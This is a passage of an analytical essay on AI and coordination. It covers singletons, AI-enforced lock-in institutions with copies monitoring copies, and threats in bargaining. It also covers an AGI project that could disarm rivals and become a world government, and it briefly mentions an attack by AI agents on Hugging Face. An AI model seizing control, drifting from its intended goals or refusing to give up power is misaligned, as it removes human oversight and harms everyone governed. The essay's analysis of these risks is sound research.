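Oil states offer a partial test, since a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as a warning, and many are dictatorships. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Institutions that already work may therefore survive the loss of the conditions that produced them. But oil states still need people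 to run their hospitals, police and armies, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People without jobs could likewise keep their votes, and could own shares in the companies that replaced them. But votes and shares are rights that somebody has to enforce. Pensioners live among relatives, workers and officials who expect to grow old and who would object if the government cancelled pensions. These rights would be much easier to take away if nobody able to resist had a stake in keeping them.

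AI delegates might also represent people who had lost their economic power and warn them early enough to act. This would help most while people still had something to bargain with. It would help less if companies and governments had much better delegates than everyone else, given how much a stronger agent gained in Anthropic's market.

The argument about gradual change is harder to test than the one about coups because the change could take decades and would involve the whole of society. A slower change would also give people more time to respond. They could tax machines, spread ownership or strengthen voting rights while governments still depended on the public, but only if enough people agreed on what to do.

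### Can a tool favour the many?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, argues in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) that many institutions work only if some people can't coordinate. For example, sellers in a market must not fix prices, and voters in an election must not sell their votes. He therefore wants systems that let everyone act together but make it hard for a small group to act against the rest.

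Conspirators may have moral scruples, quarrel over how to divide the gains, or betray one another, and the people they harm may organise against them. Competition authorities already encourage betrayal by letting the first cartel member who confesses escape punishment or pay a smaller fine.

Many of the tools described earlier would weaken these obstacles. AI negotiators could help a cartel divide its profits. A sealed intermediary that deleted its records would leave a member who wanted to confess with less evidence to hand over. Most importantly, cartel members, like rival states, have no court to enforce their agreements, so a program that held every member's deposit could help deter price-cutting as well as treaty violations.

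Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests find it easier to recognise what they share and act on it. If rents rise by $25 a month per flat, a landlord with 10,000 flats gains $250,000 a month, while each tenant loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The AI delegates Krier describes might help tenants claim compensation together, but landlords could afford better delegates.

Forethought still thinks some of these tools are worth developing. It expects others to build them anyway, perhaps with less care, and hopes the public will use them to organise against abuses. It considers some designs safer than others, particularly open discussion tools and widely shared software for finding weaknesses in constitutions and company rules. If only a few people had such software, they could exploit the weaknesses instead of fixing them.

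Another proposal is to give an oversight body an AI tool that compares an institution's private records with its public claims. Forethought cites the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of innocent people because of errors in its Horizon computer system. Such a tool helps citizens more than conspirators because it examines those already in power and reports to the public. It works less well against an institution that falsifies its records, and a government would have to allow access to them.

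Making information public does not always favour the many, as the German petrol data show. Everyone could see the prices, but two stations could make better use of them than thousands of drivers could. The designer of such a system could show prices to buyers immediately and to sellers after a delay, but a seller could pose as a buyer.

A service could also refuse to arrange any deal with fewer than 1,000 verified members, or publish every agreement it helped to make. Such rules could make the service unattractive to a cartel, but the conspirators would then use something else, such as an AI model running on their own computers. Design rules are more effective where one supplier serves a whole industry, though even there someone must enforce them. RealPage's settlement, for instance, changes how the software works and also appoints a monitor.

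A rule against small secret groups would also restrict groups with legitimate aims. Forethought observes that tyrants have long tried to limit whom their subjects can meet. A tenants' association may begin with three neighbours who don't want their landlord to know, and resistance to a dictator usually starts with a few people who trust one another. A tool can count its users and check whether they meet in private, but this doesn't show whether they plan to overthrow a democracy or restore one.

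## A single guiding superintelligence or AI-assisted agreements

Alexander would end harmful competition by putting one benevolent power above everyone. Krier would let people keep bargaining with help from AI agents, while a state enforces a few firm rules. Alexander's single power could be cruel or mistaken with nobody left to stop it, and an agreement reached through Krier's bargaining could leave out someone able to do enormous damage.

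### The Gardener

Alexander's answer to multipolar traps is the Gardener, a superintelligence that would share human values and be too powerful for anyone to compete with. It could protect art, love and leisure even when they gave no competitive advantage, because no rival could overtake it by sacrificing them. He thinks such a system is within reach because, if AI can design better AI, one system might improve so quickly that the others never catch up.

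*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a broader category, the singleton, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could contain people with many different aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might limit itself to keeping the peace, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

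Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and a small group using a technological breakthrough to dispossess everyone else. He also mentions evolution towards a future nobody would want, which Sotala fears. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by denying extra computers to minds that had given up everything except work.

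The main danger is that a singleton turns out badly. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so it would lack these checks. Bostrom also warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very harmful while other powers can still resist.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which might then last forever. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend is fairly weak evidence for the final step, because groups often unite against a common rival, and a world government would have none. He also expects better surveillance and AI to make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography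 could make centralised control harder.

### Can a ruler stand outside competition?

Alexander considers a human version of the garden, in which a strong ruler walls off a country and makes its markets serve human interests. He rejects it because foreign armies, diseases, ideas and cheap goods would still get in. The ruler would have to compete the way other countries do, lose to them, or spend more and more on keeping these threats out.

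An AI that ruled the whole world could escape competition more fully than any human ruler. Foreign competition can force a government to reverse its policies. Japan had suppressed guns almost completely, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman recount in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A human ruler of the whole world would have no foreign rivals, but he would still grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who could turn against him. An AI wouldn't age, and copies of it could do the soldiers' and officials' work.

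The Gardener's developers would probably build it during a race, though, and the race could affect how carefully they chose and tested its values. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, hostile teams neglected precautions to win. The Gardener would escape competition only after winning, when it would be too late for anyone else to correct its developers' mistakes. If two such systems appeared at about the same time, they would still compete with each other.

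Alexander admits that perfect coordination from above risks another Stalin, but he still concludes that a Gardener is the only way out. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that whether a Gardener is needed depends on how badly decent values really do in competition, and on how well beings smarter than humans would coordinate without a ruler. If superintelligent AIs could make binding agreements with each other, perhaps through programs like Tennenholtz's, they might avoid many traps by themselves. Carlsmith also points out that societies developed checks and balances and individual rights partly in response to rulers who wanted too much control.

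An obedient superintelligence could be dangerous too. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic problem is how much power such a system gives itself or its user. A system that did exactly what a dictator or a doomsday cult told it to could cause enormous harm.

### Many bargainers under shared rules

Krier wants the state to become a "framework guarantor". AI agents would settle everyday conflicts over traffic or noise, while the state would define people's rights, enforce contracts and forbid anything that could cause a catastrophe. Each agent would follow its owner's wishes within limits set by its supplier, which would have to obey the law.

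Krier expects there to be many AI systems because running the most capable model for every small job would be too expensive. He also thinks many systems would be safer than one. If one person's agent serves its owner badly, the damage is limited and others can learn from it, but the failure of a single central AI would be catastrophic. This safety argument works only if agents fail independently, and Krier himself expects many of them to be derived from a few general models, so one flaw could appear in millions of agents at once. The low cost of small models also wouldn't stop one developer from building a general system far stronger than the rest.

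Bargaining might also help people whose values differ. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss moral trade, in which people make deals to improve the world by their own standards. In one of their examples, Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter. People who cared about the welfare of digital minds could likewise pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better.

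Agreements between groups with different values could produce very large gains. Suppose two groups have equal claims to 1,000 galaxies. The first wants the whole Milky Way for a comfortable human civilisation and cares little about the rest. The second wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If the groups divide every galaxy in half, each gets half of what it wants. But if the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other 999, the first gets nearly everything it wants and the second gets 99.9 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make such deals easier to find and provide contracts that nobody can break.

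Not all values fit together this well. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with their own preferred kind of mind, they can hardly do better than taking half the galaxies each. But some goals can share the same resources. People who value only happiness and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both. Similar values don't guarantee easy bargains, however. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

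### What threats could do

The same tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If Bob gives in, he loses resources to someone who will spend them on things he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would consider either outcome worse than if Alice had never existed.

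A few threats, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of successful trade. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to things Bob values and 1 per cent goes to carrying out threats against him. If it takes 100 units of what he values to make up for one unit of deliberate suffering, his total is 99 − 100 = −1, and he would prefer an empty universe. Forethought's summary of its paper *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if threats aren't prevented, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

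A law against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would accept one or that it would last. The groups that gain most from threats have the most reason to refuse. Binding them anyway would require an enforcer stronger than any of them, which would bring the agreement closer to a singleton.

A majority that controls enforcement could also destroy value by banning something that it finds unimportant but that a minority values more than anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the result of bargaining depends on who has power when it begins. If only a few people can bargain, trade may satisfy all of them and still do nothing for everyone else.

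### When an agreement is itself a singleton

Bostrom allows for a singleton with no ruler. People could follow a moral code that requires them to treat other followers better than outsiders. If enough people followed it and could tell who else did, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join. The code would count as a singleton if everyone followed it and it was detailed enough to direct the world towards common goals.

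Suppose following the code means giving up 2 a year, and the better treatment is worth 5 times the share of people who already follow it. At 30 per cent, followers gain 1.5 and lose 2, so outsiders stay out and followers have a reason to leave. At 50 per cent, followers gain 2.5, so outsiders join, which makes joining more attractive to the remaining outsiders. The code spreads by itself once more than 40 per cent follow it.

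This doesn't make the code good. Alexander's country of electric shocks has a self-enforcing code too.

Not every treaty would create a singleton under Bostrom's definition. A treaty that banned one weapon and let its members leave would control neither taxes nor territory, and it couldn't stop a powerful member from undermining it. A permanent treaty whose enforcer could defeat any violator would be much closer to a singleton. Whoever controlled that enforcer could probably add new rules, even if the original treaty covered only one weapon.

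The two proposals therefore overlap. Krier's state is already the highest authority within its territory. If it covered the whole world, it would look much like a version of Bostrom's singleton that does little except keep the peace. Otherwise, his proposal leaves relations between states much as they are now. A worldwide agreement differs from Alexander's Gardener mainly in how much the enforcer controls and whether people can change its rules or replace it.

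### How AI could keep a settlement in force

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how an institution run by AI could enforce almost any settlement for at least millions of years. For example, a group of states that wanted to ban certain weapons permanently could use such an institution to enforce the ban.

The states would begin by training an AI to understand the ban, including how its founders would want difficult cases handled. The AI could then answer questions about weapons the founders never imagined, which a written treaty can't do. The states would store copies of it around the world so that no local fire or earthquake could destroy the record of the founders' intentions. They would also use digital error correction, which repairs damaged data using redundant information.

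The AI would also have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter its goals. For an important decision, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know. To check that the result didn't depend on how someone had presented the facts, it could brief several copies differently and let them compare conclusions. For everyday work, the institution could use AI systems that it tested thoroughly and reset often, with less experienced copies monitoring the more experienced ones.

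Voting among copies of an AI can make random errors extremely rare. If each of nine copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 80 million. But if the original misunderstood the ban, every copy will inherit the mistake, so if the chance of such a misunderstanding is 0.1 per cent, adding more votes won't reduce it.

The institution would need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that loyal AI systems do all its essential work. It would then have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. They argue that AI could watch every person if necessary, using a small fraction of a rich future society's output, though they expect much less surveillance to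 be enough.

They claim only that such an institution is feasible. It would require AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. They think this would be easier for a dominant institution, because it could use slow, costly safety methods without losing to a less careful rival. They are also less sure they have found every way an AI's goals might drift. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says he isn't confident that events with such lasting effects will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter.

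The mechanism could also help the rising state B in the earlier example, which can't credibly promise to be generous later. If A and B designed an AI together and gave it enough force to make B hand over 0.75 of next year's prize, A could accept peace. But both states would still have to verify the AI's goals and trust it with an army, so they would face the same difficulties as with AI inspectors, on a much larger scale.

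A settlement that lasts for millions of years could also preserve a bad idea for that long. An institution that tried to prevent any change in its values might forbid new technology or even stop philosophical enquiry. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a better institution might allow only changes from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then change the settlement, as long as the AI didn't decide which votes counted.

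### How many people an agreement must restrain

Some dangers can be prevented only if almost everyone complies. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for instructions, simple and cheap to follow, that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks science will probably produce some eventually and that superintelligence would speed this up. Krier agrees that the state would have to prevent the use of such a recipe. But if the danger is global, one country's police can't protect its citizens from people elsewhere.

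Suppose 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent a year. If an agreement fully restrained 990 of them, the yearly chance from the remaining ten would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe under the agreement would be 9.5 per cent, the same as in one year without it.

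| Situation | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| The agreement fully restrains 990 actors | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The agreement fully restrains 999 actors | 0.01% | 1% |
| It covers 990 actors but removes only 90% of their risk | 1.1% | 66% |
| It fully restrains 990, but each of the other ten has a yearly risk of 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |

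The last row may be the most realistic, because actors who refuse to join often have something to hide. In that case, inspecting the ten most dangerous actors can matter more than getting the other 990 to join.

These agreements can be compared with a singleton that can't be corrected, and that removes all risk if its designers get it right but is as bad as a catastrophe if they don't. The singleton would be safer than an agreement over the next century only if the chance of bad design were lower than that agreement's figure in the last column. That chance would have to be below 9.5 per cent for the singleton to be safer than the agreement that fully restrains 990 actors, but only below 66 per cent for it to be safer than the leakier agreement in the fourth row.

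The agreement that leaves ten actors unrestrained has about a 1 per cent chance of failing within ten years, but a 63 per cent chance within a thousand. So someone who looks far ahead will accept a riskier singleton than someone who cares mainly about the next decade. This assumes the yearly risk stays constant. People could lower it by improving the agreement and bringing in the remaining ten, or technology could raise it by giving the same power to many more people. If a million people each had the same 0.01 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, an agreement that restrained 99 per cent of them would leave 10,000 unrestrained and a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year.

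An agreement can become a permanent tyranny too, especially if restraining nearly everyone requires constant surveillance. A 5 per cent chance of this would raise the total risk over a century from 9.5 to about 14 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of designing a singleton badly. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that developers can't yet count on powerful systems to do only what their developers intend. Putting the chance of a bad design below 10 per cent today would take considerable confidence, though more research could lower that chance.

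An agreement can therefore also buy time. Suppose the chance of bad design is 20 per cent now but would fall to 10 per cent after ten years of careful work. Waiting ten years under the agreement that leaves ten actors unrestrained, and then building the singleton, carries a total risk of about 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for building it now. Waiting is worse if the agreement is weak. With no agreement at all, the risk of catastrophe during the ten-year wait alone would be 63 per cent.

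### It takes coordination to build the mechanism

A worldwide agreement to restrain dangerous actors would have to get through all four steps of an agreement. Rivals that can't agree to test their models for six months seem unlikely to agree on a shared AI that controls an army. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and argues that it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but acknowledges that the political will to do so doesn't yet exist.

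One reply is that the agreement can start small. In the example of the moral code, joining benefits you once 40 per cent of the people you deal with follow it. A few countries that trade mostly with each other could pass that threshold even if they were a small part of the world. Other countries would then gain by joining as their trade with the group grew. This works better for agreements on trade than for agreements on dangerous weapons, since a state that cares little about trade can stay outside and keep its weapons.

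Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could also aim at first to last only a few decades, and strengthen itself as its members gained experience. Krier likewise expects people to start by trusting agents with office thermostats and household chores, then with larger matters, perhaps including disputes between states. Small successes would improve the software and people's confidence in it. But neighbours who settle a parking dispute live under the same courts, so their success is weak evidence that rival states could do the same.

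A disaster might create the missing political will. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan if humanity might not recover from the first one, but a smaller accident might be enough if somebody had already drafted a workable agreement.

The same objection applies to a singleton that many countries create together. A single developer that got far ahead wouldn't need anyone's consent to create one, so the objection wouldn't apply, but this is an advantage only for those who trust the developer.

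### A superintelligence may arrive first

International agreements often take years to negotiate, and AI may advance too quickly for that. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned one. The project would choose whose instructions its AI follows. If that AI quickly produced superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals without killing anyone and stop them from building their own superintelligence, and it would then decide whether to share power.

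For a single superintelligence to guide the world, AI progress would have to be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. A private company would find it difficult to take control because its government could watch it and step in. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding equipment needed to make chips. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know how likely this scenario is, but they think it is likely enough to plan for.

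They reply that the project itself should be run by agreement, preferably among a coalition of democratic governments rather than by a single company or country, so that some members could resist if another became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly weighted by its population when the project began, so that none could win control by creating millions of digital citizens. After a set number of years, the founders would renegotiate the whole arrangement, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then, advanced AI could help the founders design a better government.

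MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views only weakly, and their plan has difficulties. A temporary government with a superintelligence might refuse to step down, like Acemoglu's ruler who can't bind himself to a promise. The founders could train the AI to stop obeying them on the expiry date, but outsiders would have to verify that they had done so. Under the plan, the coalition would also offer other countries benefits and promise to respect their sovereignty. Countries that didn't believe this promise might steal the model or attack the project before it succeeded.

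The other reply is to delay superintelligence until there is a better agreement. But the international treaty proposal warns that advances in AI could make it less effective, presumably because developers would need fewer of the chips that inspectors can count. Yet political support may grow only as AI becomes more capable and alarming. A treaty that would have worked in 2025 may therefore no longer be enough by the time governments are willing to sign it.
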